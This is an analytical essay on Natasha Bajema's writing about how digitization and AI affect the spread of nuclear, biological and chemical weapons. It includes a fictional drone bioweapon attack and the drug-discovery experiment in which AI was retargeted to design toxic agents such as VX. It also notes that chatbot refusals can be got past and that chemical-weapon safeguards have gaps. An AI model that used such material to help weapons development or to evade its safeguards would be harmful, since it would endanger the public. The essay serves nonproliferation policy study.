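# Natasha Bajema on AI, weapons of mass destruction and emerging technology

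## Her career and her 2018 paper on digital technology and WMD

Natasha Bajema is an American specialist in weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since the 2010s she has written about how digital technology, and later artificial intelligence, changes the spread of these weapons. She has a doctorate in international relations from the Fletcher School at Tufts University and worked on nuclear policy and emerging technology within the US government for more than a decade, according to her profile at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research institute in Monterey, California.

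She spent much of that time at National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate school for officers and officials, where she joined the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction in October 2008. Between 2010 and 2013 she was on loan to the Pentagon's office for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs and to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works against nuclear proliferation abroad. She later directed the Converging Risks Lab at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, and then moved to CNS as senior research associate and co-editor of the *Nonproliferation Review*, a journal on the spread and control of WMD. Her profile still lists both titles, but the more recent staff list on CNS's *Experts* page does not include her among staff or affiliates, so she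 has probably left, and her current post is unclear.

Bajema's authority comes from having worked in the agencies. She has first-hand knowledge of the setting when she writes about why offices fail to work together or why governments struggle to agree on a control list. She relies on other people's research for what an amateur can do with a gene-editing kit or a 3D printer, so her claims about that are only as strong as the research.

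Her earlier work dealt with terrorism. She edited the third edition of *Terrorism and Counterterrorism* (2009), a McGraw-Hill reader for students, with Russell Howard, a retired brigadier general, and Major Reid Sawyer. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the collection covers the religious and political roots of terrorism, suicide bombing, government responses and the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

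### What the nonproliferation regime controls

Governments try to stop the spread of WMD through treaties, inspections, export controls and sanctions, which specialists call the nonproliferation regime. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance by inspecting nuclear plants and accounting for uranium and plutonium. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban those weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Supplier countries coordinate their export controls through voluntary groups, which list sensitive goods to keep from suspicious buyers. In 2003 the United States and its partners added the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which more than 100 countries have agreed to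 intercept suspect shipments. A year later, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all member states to outlaw WMD work by terrorists and other private actors.

Most of this machinery works on physical things. In *WMD in the Digital Age*, Bajema (2018) explains that this is because the underlying technologies matured during the Cold War or earlier, when there were hardly any computer networks, and because every such weapon starts from fissile material, a toxic chemical or a pathogen. A proliferator, meaning a state or group that seeks WMD, had to obtain the material and find somewhere to process it. Inspectors, customs officers and intelligence services could look for both. Possession was also evidence of intent, since few people have a legitimate reason to own weapons-usable uranium.

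Her account is a little too simple. Dual-use goods, which have both peaceful and weapons uses, caused problems for the regime well before the internet, as she acknowledges, and the chemical industry handles toxic substances in bulk. The biological and chemical conventions therefore prohibit by purpose, so a substance that is banned in a shell can be lawful in a factory. Export-control law has also long covered blueprints and technical data as well as hardware. But she is right about enforcement, because an official can open a crate at a port and has no comparably good way to check an email attachment.

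### The project and the scenario

National Defense University published the paper on October 25, 2018. It came from Emergence and Convergence, a multi-year project funded mainly by a Pentagon office for countering WMD. Bajema led the project with her colleague Diane DiEuliis at the university's WMD Center. The project's papers dealt with 3D printing, advanced robotics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology (the design and construction of living things from standard genetic parts). AI, the subject of her 2025 expert study, was not among these topics. In the 2018 paper, she treats AI mostly as a future tool for finding patterns in large datasets and for letting drones fly with less human control.

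Before the paper, from June to December 2016, the center surveyed experts on the risks and opportunities of emerging technologies and their effect on WMD. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so that members can revise their judgments without deferring to whoever is most senior. Bajema (2018) published the written results that April in *Emergence and Convergence*. In the October paper she uses no figures from the survey and argues from examples, so her claims need to be judged on those examples.

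Bajema defines "emerging" technologies as innovations that let small groups and individuals acquire capabilities that may rival those of larger institutions. This definition assumes one of her conclusions, since it excludes any technology that helps only rich states, however much it changes their arsenals.

She opens the paper with an invented news story in which terrorists release a biological weapon over a sports stadium from a swarm of drones controlled from a smartphone. They bought the drones from an online retailer and got the swarming software for free. They made the genome of a dangerous virus with a desktop DNA synthesizer and genetic data from the internet, then grew the virus in a garage laboratory. They left no physical trace at the stadium, and the police have no leads on where they launched the attack. She argues that three trends make such an attack possible: digitization,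 convergence and democratization.

### Digitization

Bajema uses "digitization" to mean turning physical things and processes into data that people can copy, send and compute on. Her main biological example is genomes, which she and colleagues had discussed at greater length earlier that year in a paper on the digitization of biology. For nuclear weapons, she uses the example of A. Q. Khan, who in 1975 took paper blueprints for centrifuges from his employer in the Netherlands and went home to Pakistan. He built a supply network for Pakistan's nuclear program and later sold parts, designs and advice to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

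Khan's network collapsed in 2003. The CIA had infiltrated a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts. Intelligence officers followed several containers from there to Dubai and onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. With Germany's permission, the ship changed course for Italy, where officials found the Libya-bound parts in the hold. Every step in the detection involved an object that somebody could watch or seize. Bajema then asks what would happen if Khan had owned 3D printers. Designs would travel as files, and small workshops could print parts near the buyer, leaving fewer large factories to infiltrate and fewer ships to stop. The Proliferation Security Initiative, she writes, "addresses a physical problem, not a digital one." The incentive to sell would also grow, because a second copy of a file costs its seller almost nothing, and an underpaid weapons scientist might find that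 tempting.

One limit of the argument, which she notes in a footnote, is that a digital blueprint does not by itself cover the finishing and assembly of a printed part. A larger one is that no file can replace enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes an industrial effort that inspectors and satellite analysts can still look for. Digitization therefore reduces the evidence left by trade in nuclear components, but it does not make the nuclear material, the main bottleneck, easier to obtain.

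Skill has been as much of a barrier as material. Specialists speak of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. When the biologist Craig Venter's team made a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010, he reported that experienced molecular biologists had to work out new methods at each stage through long trial and error. Bajema argues that digitization moves part of this skill into design files, automated machines and instructional video, and she calls the result embedded expertise. Her examples are real but mostly involve benign uses. The Sellafield nuclear site in Britain scanned a waste container and printed a lid to fit it. The Kansas City Plant, which makes non-nuclear components for American warheads, began using 3D printing in 2015. A journal of filmed experiments had published more than 8,000 videos, many showing techniques that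 are hard to describe in writing.

She says the effect is uneven and some hands-on skills will always need demonstration and repetition. She quotes the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker's warning that standard genetic parts can behave differently from one cell type or laboratory to the next.

Her point about speed is less convincing. She compares the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, which took weeks to reach the journals, with a modern finding that would spread worldwide in a day. Yet by her own account, Niels Bohr was telling physicists in Washington about fission in January 1939. She says secrecy hampered Germany, which kept pursuing scarce heavy water because physicists in America withheld their results on graphite. The episode better illustrates the importance of that secrecy, which she doubts scientists could maintain today, when careers depend on publishing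 first and anyone can read a result as soon as it is online.

The last effect concerns attacks that need no weapon. As industrial plants connect their control systems to networks, an intruder might cause a chemical release from a distance. To show how deadly a release can be, Bajema cites the disaster at the Bhopal pesticide plant in India, which killed nearly 4,000 people. She describes it as alleged sabotage. That explanation came from the American parent company, Union Carbide, and many others dispute it, but the death toll supports her point about consequences either way.

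### Convergence

Convergence is a looser idea, and Bajema admits that experts do not agree on what it means. Some use the word for several technologies coming together in one product, and others for whole fields merging, as physics, chemistry and biology do in nanotechnology. Her example is the smartphone. Phone makers needed small, cheap motion sensors and satellite-navigation receivers, and they bought so many that the price fell. Drone makers then put the same kinds of parts into hobby aircraft. In the stadium story, the phone therefore matters less as a remote control than as the product whose huge market made the drones affordable. Few people who monitored weapons programs would have thought to monitor phone components as well. Bajema calls such things "enablers of enablers."

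Emerging technologies are hard to add to existing export-control lists, which name items that member governments agree to keep from certain buyers. Each listed item needs a definition, and a technology that changes quickly and spans several industries is hard to define. Members must also accept the commercial cost of restricting sales. That cost is small for plutonium but very large for printers, gene-editing tools or drones that hospitals, farms and factories want to buy, and each government hopes its own companies will lead the market. Bajema thinks agreement on such listings will be "difficult, if not impossible." Domestic coordination is also getting harder, because a few security agencies used to settle WMD questions between them, while more than 20 federal agencies have a stake in nanotechnology.

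Convergence also means that investigators can no longer infer intent from possession. She describes the new tools as value neutral. A gene-editing kit, for example, is legal to own in the United States, and finding one doesn't show what its owner means to do. The point is fair, but the change is one of degree, since a fermenter or a tank of chlorine raised the same difficulty decades ago.

Convergence better explains why institutions lag than why any particular threat arises. Bajema's strongest real-world example is the Islamic State's use of modified hobby drones, which took its opponents by surprise, but those drones dropped explosives and involved no WMD.

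### Democratization

The third trend is the movement of advanced technology from governments and large companies to startups, hobbyists and individuals. Bajema's clearest example is a plastic pistol. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a group around the Texas law student Cody Wilson, posted a design that could be made on a low-cost 3D printer. People downloaded the file about 100,000 times before the State Department ordered it offline under the rules on arms exports. Copies soon appeared on sites outside US jurisdiction, and enforcement made later monitoring harder because enthusiasts moved to encrypted, anonymous channels. Wilson sued in 2015 and the department eventually settled, but in August 2018 a federal judge in Seattle temporarily blocked the release, so the matter was still in court when Bajema wrote.

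Bajema concludes from cases like this that the intervention point, her term for the place in the chain where a rule takes effect, is shifting. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper. Treaties bind states, and export controls bind the firms that make and sell equipment. If a person can make the item at home, the rule has to reach that person, and a treaty can do that only through each country's own laws and police.

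Drone registration shows how hard it is to regulate these technologies. From 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration required hobbyists with drones between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register, pay five dollars and mark the aircraft with a registration number. Someone who plans an attack will not register, and a police officer cannot tell who owns a drone in flight. Bajema still sees some value in the rule because it helps separate law-abiding owners from the rest. But if one government finds regulation this hard, she doubts that many governments together could do more than share good practices. She adds that states may be losing their standing to set norms for technologies that private firms now develop and understand better than governments do.

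A pistol and a drone are consumer products, however. Extending her argument to a virus or a bomb requires assuming that the materials and skills for WMD will spread in the same way, and she has much less evidence for that. She says early in the paper that there had so far been "few direct links" between emerging technologies and WMD.

### What the stadium attack does and does not show

The stadium story combines all three trends. The 2018 paper boldly states that the potential for non-state actors to carry out such an attack "already exists today." In May 2019, Bajema returned to the scenario on her podcast for writers of technology thrillers. She said such an attack was "not at all" easy, but was now a possibility that people needed to think about. Both statements can be true, but they give quite different impressions, and the body of the paper better supports the second.

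The drones and software in the story were already available in 2018, cheaply or for free, but the biology was less accessible. Scientists had built a working poliovirus from sequence data in 2002, and a Canadian team had more recently reconstructed horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, but these were professional scientists with proper laboratories. The terrorists in the story own a desktop DNA synthesizer, yet later in the same paper Bajema writes that a newly invented method "could potentially lead" to desktop DNA printers. She notes that turning DNA into a viable virus takes further expertise, and she calls growing a synthetic organism in quantity very challenging. The story covers these steps in half a sentence, but the attack depends on all of them, so the low price of the drones is little guide to how likely it is.

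As a forecast, the scenario goes further than its author's evidence supports, but it is more useful as a test of the nonproliferation regime. The drones are lawful consumer goods, and the software has no seller to license. No pathogen crosses a border, and there is no ship to divert, as there was with the BBC China. The Biological Weapons Convention and the national laws behind it forbid the whole enterprise, but they give officials very few places to interrupt it. That weakness matters even if the attack is improbable, and it does not depend on how soon an amateur could grow a virus.

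### Her recommendations and the argument about silos

Bajema thinks the old controls are failing. She argues that applying the same kind of control to emerging technologies is "doomed to fail" and would also hurt American companies. She wants policymakers to reconsider how they view the WMD threat, how they counter it and possibly how they define WMD.

Her recommendations are more modest. She advises officials to bring cyber expertise into the offices that counter WMD, which have treated the two subjects as separate. She also wants them to spend more on forecasting and horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of change) and share the results across government. She regrets the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress its own technical advice. Finally, she suggests that officials explore partnerships with private companies, as the military was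 already doing through new bodies such as the Air Force's AFWERX. None of these measures would have stopped the stadium attack. She presents them as preparation for a larger redesign, which she does not specify.

In June 2021 the WMD Center, where Bajema used to work, considered whether to class cyber threats as WMD and concluded that this was neither warranted nor to the country's advantage. Bajema had not explicitly proposed that step, but it is the most obvious way to act on the suggestion she made about the definition of WMD while at the center.

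She returned to the first recommendation in May 2019 in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy, with an article on breaking down bureaucratic silos. The article again opens with the stadium attack. In the podcast episode about it, Bajema explains that WMD are very old technologies, that most of the tools against them date from before the late 1990s, and that officials still think of the problem as physical. She also recalls briefing an advisory committee for senior government leaders on the digitization of WMD. One of the committee's most senior members, a distinguished scientist, held up a pen, asked her what it was, and told her that he avoided computers as much as possible.

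The story is engaging but weak evidence, as she partly concedes when she warns listeners that she is generalizing about generations. The case for joining the two fields doesn't depend on it. Cyber specialists could help trace stolen design files or protect a chemical plant's control system, which traditional arms inspectors aren't trained to do. They would be much less help in judging whether an untrained group can turn genetic data into a living virus, as the stadium attack would require.

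## What AI adds to weapons programs: the 2024 primer and the 2025 expert study

In 2018 Bajema treated AI mostly as a tool of the future. With ChatGPT in everyday use, she wrote *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, a guide to the technology for diplomats and officials, which CNS published on December 4, 2024. The guide divides machine learning into two broad types (Bajema 2024).

Bajema uses "predictive AI" to mean a specialized model that developers train on a large, curated dataset to do one defined job, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a cat. Its answers have some likelihood of being right, and it needs new data and training to do a different job. Generative AI learns the patterns in a vast amount of material, mostly from the internet, and produces new text, images, code or designs that resemble it. ChatGPT's answers to the same question will differ in wording and sometimes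 in facts, because its design includes an element of chance. Bajema uses the distinction as a teaching device. Both types predict from data, and some systems combine them, such as AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure.

Bajema thinks the public debate has put "too much emphasis" on the large general models behind chatbots and too little on predictive AI. Many nonproliferation specialists once assumed that AI, being digital, had little to do with physical weapons programs. That view reversed after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but armed forces had already been using predictive tools for years. She cites Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out possible targets in drone footage. She expects predictive AI to be the first type to affect weapons programs too, at the stages that already run on data and automation.

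Bajema gives three reasons why chatbots were of limited use to someone seeking WMD. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, although determined users can sometimes get past the refusals. Chatbots also make up plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, which a user without expertise cannot tell from sound advice. And reading about a technique does not give anyone the tacit knowledge to carry it out. She therefore calls the early alarm overblown. But she also says there were no reliable benchmarks for how much a model could help a weapons program, and that companies published only broad summaries of their own tests. Without benchmarks, it would have been safer to call the alarm unproven.

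### Data as the limit, for inspectors too

The primer's main argument is that AI will help only where somebody has collected relevant, representative data. An average algorithm with good data can beat a better one with poor data, and much of the important data in the WMD field is secret, rare or unrepresentative of the problem at hand.

This also applies to people trying to stop proliferation. Bajema suggests that predictive tools could search satellite images for unusual construction, check shipping manifests and cargo X-rays for suspicious goods, and flag odd patterns in trade. Generative models could summarize documents, draft reports and simulate treaty negotiations for training. The clerical uses are the most plausible. A tool that looks for secret weapons sites has very few past examples to learn from. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*,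 count four clear cases of clandestine nuclear work uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Such a tool may be good at spotting unusual activity, but people will still have to work out what it means.

Bajema's account of what models can do is now out of date. In late 2024 she described models that mostly could not look up anything beyond their training data and lacked the memory for problems with many steps. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks through other software, were at an early experimental stage. Models now routinely search the web, and as agents they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, recount that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model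 could find and exploit unknown software flaws. They also cite a safety report from the same year, which found that several leading labs had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. This does not prove that the models help, but the labs evidently no longer think the worry is exaggerated.

### The expert study

Bajema had called for measurements of what models can do, but she collected expert judgment in her next project instead. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) ask how AI might change the spread of WMD over the next five to ten years. Mara Zarka is a research associate at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which CNS and the Austrian foreign ministry set up in 2010. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that counters WMD, funded the year of research.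 The cover is dated September 2025, but the paper did not come out until January 29, 2026.

The team wrote a survey of about 150 questions based on a literature review and interviews. Respondents answered some questions on a rating scale and others with comments. They saw the sections that matched their expertise and interests and could skip any question. Most core questions received 20 to 42 responses on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Respondents came from government, universities and industry, mostly in the United States and allied countries. The team then held a workshop where experts used forecasting techniques to sketch near-term scenarios and identify trends to watch.

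The study's design uses Bajema's older idea of digitization. AI can directly affect a step in weapons work only after somebody has turned that step into data or given it to machines that software can run. The study also includes an indirect route through tools such as 3D printers and gene synthesizers, which turn digital designs into physical things.

### Three arguments for caution about the threat

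Bajema and Zarka first ask why a proliferator would use AI at all. They assume such an actor weighs benefits against drawbacks. Scientists solved many of the technical problems of WMD decades ago, and their methods still work. Proliferators often still lack material, facilities or experts, which software does not supply. Where they lack knowledge, an AI model needs relevant data to provide it, and governments and companies keep much of that data to themselves. A custom model also takes computing power and AI specialists. Bajema and Zarka conclude that many proliferators would be better off with traditional methods and in the near term "may not turn to AI at all."

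This argument is persuasive when applied to a government deciding whether to build its own model, but less so when applied to chatbots, which cost little or nothing and involve no investment decision. Also, a traditional method is an alternative only for people who know how to use it, and a newcomer might turn to AI to learn it.

Writers on AI and biological weapons worry about "uplift," the capability AI adds for less skilled actors, and "raising the ceiling," the capability it adds for skilled ones. Bajema and Zarka argue that more capability does not automatically mean more danger, because a threat also requires intent, which depends on politics, strategy and tolerance for risk. They add that few actors in history have had both the means and the will. Terrorists, for instance, can usually get conventional weapons more easily and control them better. Bajema and Zarka suspect that analysts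 who overlook intent have exaggerated the biological risk and neglected the nuclear and chemical ones.

The distinction is sound, but intent depends partly on capability, because people adjust their aims to what they think they can achieve. Allison and Herzog expect that some states that once thought a bomb too difficult to build may come to see it as feasible. And if many more people acquire a dangerous capability, more of them will intend to use it, even if that intent is very rare. Intent is also hard to observe, and the study offers no way to measure it.

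Finally, Bajema and Zarka divide the whole development pathway into five stages: research and development, acquisition of materials and equipment, production at scale, weaponization (turning the material into a usable weapon), and delivery to the target. AI helps most at the start, where much of the work is reading, modeling and design. Later stages depend on physical materials and on people who can handle them, and a design that works in a simulation may fail in a laboratory. A proliferator has to succeed at all five stages, so help with the early ones is not enough to produce a weapon. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions could put the answers into practice.

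This is the best of the three arguments, but it is less reassuring about some actors than others. A state that already has the materials and engineers may be stuck at just the stage where AI is useful. Much also depends on what tacit knowledge consists of. Bajema and Zarka accept that a model can record experts' insights and suggest fixes when something goes wrong. They do not think it can replace manual skill or improvisation, and they expect teams to need new hands-on skills to work with AI. Allison and Herzog, by contrast, think models may be able to walk less experienced staff through technical steps. AI could lower the barrier quickly if novices mostly lack a patient adviser, but it will do so slowly if they mostly lack practice. Settling this would take experiments with people doing practical work rather than a survey of opinions.

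### Building a nuclear weapon, stage by stage

In nuclear research and development, AI can search the scientific literature, run simulations and analyze large datasets. The basic science is old and public, but governments keep the details of working designs secret, so general models have little good data on those designs. The established nuclear powers would gain little because they have already refined their designs, though countries starting out might gain more.

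At the acquisition stage, AI could make supply chains more efficient and perhaps help hide purchases. In production, it could help operators run enrichment plants and predict equipment failures. Together with 3D printing and robotics, it could also improve the manufacture of some parts, though respondents doubted this would include the most specialized ones, such as plutonium cores. In weaponization, better simulations could replace some physical tests. In delivery, AI could improve missile guidance and, for states that already have nuclear weapons, play a part in early warning and command.

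None of this provides highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so AI, like digital blueprints, leaves the main barrier in place. Fissile material is hard to make, and its production is hard to hide. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel) produce detectable emissions or need large facilities, whereas a small laboratory can be enough for the final weapons work. Inspectors have therefore long concentrated on the material.

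The study is somewhat inconsistent about how well this barrier will hold. The main text concludes that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear program, but the appendix warns that AI combined with 3D printing and robotics "could significantly reduce production barriers" and could also shrink a program's footprint and help it avoid detection. A program that is easier to hide would be a serious change even if fissile material stays just as hard to make.

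### The race between hiding and finding

David Allison, a political scientist at Yale, and Stephen Herzog, a CNS scholar, concentrate on this possibility. Herzog helped edit Bajema's primer, but in their article they cite it as an example of "nonproliferation optimism." They describe a race between technologies that help proliferators and technologies that help others detect them. Commercial demand steadily advances the technologies that help proliferators, while detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

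They model the race mathematically. Proliferators' ability to evade detection, P, starts at 20 and can grow to at most 120. The world's ability to detect them, D, starts at 50 and rises in steps. The gap P − D determines the chance that a secret program escapes notice. The model multiplies that chance by the rate at which states start such programs, on average one every 20 years, and adds up the results over a decade. This gives R, the expected number of undetected programs. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

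The table shows that chance for three speeds of technological growth. In the last two columns, more states try to get a bomb once proliferators have a clear lead.

| Doubling time of proliferators' technology | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
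| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk when the technology grows slowly. At the fastest growth rate, it makes little difference unless more states are also tempted to seek a bomb, and even then most of the risk remains. Allison and Herzog think that, at that rate, controlling the technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb would do more good.

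They offer the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast, and it should be read that way. Even in the slowest scenario, proliferators overtake detectors after about six years, simply because of the growth rates and upgrades the model assumes. In the second and third columns, no result could exceed about 36 percent because the rate of attempts is fixed and the chance of detection never drops below 10 percent. The jump to 76 percent comes from letting the rate of attempts rise as much as fourfold. The model leaves out the alliances and rivalries that would influence decisions to make those attempts.

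The growth rates are the biggest problem. The seven-month figure reflects how fast some AI capabilities had been doubling, but doubling a model's capability does not make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide. Bajema and Zarka's point about the later stages is a good objection to these rates. Allison and Herzog cap P because they too accept that materials and physics set limits, but the cap does not justify how fast P approaches it.

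They do have a good answer to the primer's argument about data. Although a specialized model for weapons work might never attract enough customers to be worth building, companies have good reason to make general models better at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability will carry over to weapons. Progress since 2024 supports this answer, but it does not give a model access to classified designs or hands-on experience.

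### What the survey can support

Bajema and Zarka summarize the experts' view by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser," meaning that it speeds up actors who already have skills and resources but does much less for novices. Respondents expected the largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation. Bajema and Zarka conclude from this that AI has so far brought gradual rather than revolutionary change.

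It is less clear which skilled actors gain most. The summary says the greatest risks come from proliferators with existing expertise and resources, and the main text singles out capable states. The trend table for biological and chemical weapons instead emphasizes mid-level actors, such as scientists who know their field but not how to make weapons, though it also lists state programs. In both versions complete novices gain least, but the policy implications differ. If states gain most, intelligence agencies should watch weapons programs they largely know about already. If trained scientists outside such programs gain most, there are many more people to worry about, most with no connection to weapons.

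Readers cannot decide between the two from the published results. The survey produced more than 200 pages of results, but the public paper gives no percentages for any answer. It says that "most" respondents agreed or that there was a "strong consensus." With 17 people answering some questions, "most" could mean nine. The number of respondents also changed from question to question, so differences between weapon types may partly reflect who chose to answer. The paper does not say how many people the team invited.

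Bajema and Zarka say they relied on experts because there are few historical cases of anyone combining AI with WMD, there are no good datasets, and much of the literature is speculative. They deliberately favored specialists who advise or support government decision-makers. Expert opinion is a reasonable way to study proliferators' motives or the difficulty of running a weapons program, where long experience counts, but it is a weaker basis for judging what AI can do. Researchers can test today's models without any historical cases, and a weapons specialist may not know what the newest ones can do. The respondents also answered before September 2025, so they could not consider later models.

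The study ends with eight recommendations:

- Train policymakers and diplomats in AI.
- Build networks across industry, academia, government and civil society.
- Establish baselines for what AI models can contribute to WMD and test new models regularly.
- Agree on international norms for AI in nuclear weapons systems.
- Strengthen public health systems.
- Update nuclear safeguards and export controls.
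- Use AI to support nonproliferation.
- Fund technical tools, for example to detect disinformation or suspicious purchasing.

In 2018 Bajema thought traditional controls would fail if governments applied them to emerging technologies. Her support for stronger nuclear safeguards and export controls is compatible with that view, since nuclear programs still depend on material and equipment that officials can track. The study was meant to help policymakers set priorities with limited resources, but it neither ranks the eight measures nor estimates their costs. Testing should probably come first. Bajema had already asked for it in the primer, and without it officials have no good way to tell whether a new model still gives novices as little help as the experts believed.

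## Biological and chemical weapons: her assessment and the evidence since

Biology went digital earlier than the other sciences behind WMD, and Bajema wrote about the consequences before she turned to AI. *The Digitization of Biology* examined the new risks and the problems they pose for governments. She published it with Diane DiEuliis, Charles Lutes and Yong-Bee Lim in July 2018, three months before the paper with the stadium attack.

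### What it means for a genome to become data

A genome is an organism's full set of genetic instructions, held in DNA as a long sequence of four kinds of chemical unit. A sequencing machine reads their order and stores it as a string of letters, which researchers can search and edit on a computer. A synthesis machine can turn the letters back into DNA. In October, drawing on the July paper, Bajema explained that scientists who once needed a physical sample can now find a sequence in an online database and have it made. The Canadian team that rebuilt the horsepox virus spent about $100,000, which she calls rather cheap by scientific standards.

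Rules on dangerous pathogens mostly govern the organisms themselves: which laboratories may keep them, who may handle them and how they are transported. But a pathogen's genetic sequence may be public even when the organism is locked away. The one remaining check on turning a sequence into physical DNA is that companies selling synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Bajema worried that desktop machines would eventually let laboratories make the DNA themselves.

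She also worried about who was collecting genomes. By 2016 China owned more than half of the world's sequencing capacity, some of it inside American biomedical companies, and was gathering genetic and lifestyle data for a 15-year program in precision medicine. Bajema thought a biological weapons program could misuse such collections, though she did not explain how. A competitor or a hostile state could also steal companies' genetic data or tamper with it.

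Her colleagues at the WMD Center had raised related concerns that spring. In *Biodata Risks and Synthetic Biology*, DiEuliis, Lutes and Giordano (2018) covered risks from pathogens, manufacturing and the loss of privacy, and thought policy dealt with them inadequately. In *Biospecimens and the Information Landscape for Biodefense*, DiEuliis, Bajema and Winstead (2019) wrote that nobody had yet examined how merging physical samples with digital data would affect traditional biodefense. AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad (2025) report in a World Economic Forum article that 94 percent of countries still lack systems to govern dual-use biological risks.

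The same databases are now used to train AI. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes biological data, AI and manufacturing as layers of one stack that runs from information to design and eventually to physical production. By Bajema's own reasoning, AI should matter most in biology, because it can work directly only on what somebody has already turned into data.

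### Uplift, the ceiling and the biological findings

Her 2025 expert study partly supports this, but the evidence for checking it is uneven. Researchers can measure uplift fairly directly by giving one group of novices a chatbot and another group only the internet. They have no comparable test of whether AI raises the ceiling for experts, because it would require experts to do the dangerous work. As a result, most of the evidence since 2025 concerns novices, while the study is mainly concerned with people who already have some skill.

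Bajema and Zarka's respondents expected AI to help most with early biological research, where it can search the literature, predict how proteins fold and propose new proteins. They expected much less help with weaponization. Organisms are hard to keep alive and effective outside a laboratory, and weaponization has few civilian uses, so there is little data for a model to learn from.

The findings on production are harder to reconcile. In the survey summary, respondents regard AI and automation as major "uplifts" for scaling up production, above all for well-resourced actors. The trends table lists AI as having only a "limited impact" on the same step. Both could be true if automation helps a state with a factory but not a small group without one, but Bajema and Zarka don't say this explicitly.

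The survey also covered an old fear that someone might use genetic databases to build a weapon against a particular ethnic group. Most respondents agreed that AI can find genetic markers that are more common in one population than another, but added that markers unique to one population are rare, so precise targeting is scientifically doubtful. This weakens one of the more alarming interpretations of Bajema's 2018 worry about China, but doesn't reduce the concerns about privacy and theft.

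Respondents agreed most clearly about disinformation. They overwhelmingly thought generative AI could spread falsehoods that confuse a public health response, deepen panic and raise casualties from even a small attack. Somebody could also invent an outbreak, or blame a real one on an innocent country. A false report requires no pathogen, equipment or laboratory skill, so the usual barriers do not apply. Disinformation is a plausible near-term danger, but it is a different problem from proliferation, and governments would need different people to deal with it.

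Bajema and Zarka argue that biology gets too much attention compared with nuclear and chemical weapons, though they say they do not mean to play down the biological danger and mention the lessons of the recent pandemic. They compare the risks mainly by how likely actors are to seek each weapon and succeed with it, and say little about how much damage each could do. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading after its release, so a government could reasonably spend more on guarding against it even if an attack is less likely. Their argument would be stronger if they also estimated the consequences.

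### Chemistry: designing a molecule and making one

The best-known demonstration of AI's dual-use potential comes from chemistry. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) described a test at a small American company that used AI to search for new medicines. The company's software generated molecules and scored them higher for predicted medical benefit and lower for predicted toxicity. For a conference on the security implications of new science, the researchers changed the software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it.

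In under six hours the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met the chosen score threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as many new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than the known ones.

The researchers made none of the new molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Many of the molecules may also be unstable or impractical to produce. The experiment did show that the design step, which might once have taken a team of specialists a long time, had become quick for people with the right software and data. Those people were professionals, so the result is better evidence of what experts can do with these tools than of how much the tools help non-experts.

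Bajema and Zarka's findings fit the experiment fairly well, although their study does not discuss it. Respondents strongly agreed that predictive AI can help estimate toxicity and design new agents, and many pointed out that such tools already existed and were improving fast. They also said that turning a design into a weapon still takes expert chemists and suitable facilities. Proliferators may have little reason to want a new molecule, because the old ones work. Bajema and Zarka therefore expect AI to improve known types of agent more than to create fundamentally new ones, and to be most useful for planning and acquisition. People with some training in chemistry would gain most.

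The respondents thought chemistry was less automated than biology because chemical reactions are complex and dangerous to run unattended. They rejected the idea that machines could soon take over most stages of production. As with biology, they worried about disinformation, and the study suggests that a faked chemical attack could have more impact than a real one.

Bajema had already heard a more worried view in November 2024, when she interviewed Ryan Stendall, a chemist and AI safety researcher, for CNS (Bajema 2024, *Author Interview*). Stendall had co-written an article in the *Nonproliferation Review* on whether language models could help people become competent enough to carry out a chemical attack. He called chemical weapons the "lowest hanging fruit" for malicious actors because they are simpler and more accessible than nuclear or biological ones. He and his co-authors had also found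 gaps in the models' safeguards, which might block questions about a notorious agent but allow them about a less famous one.

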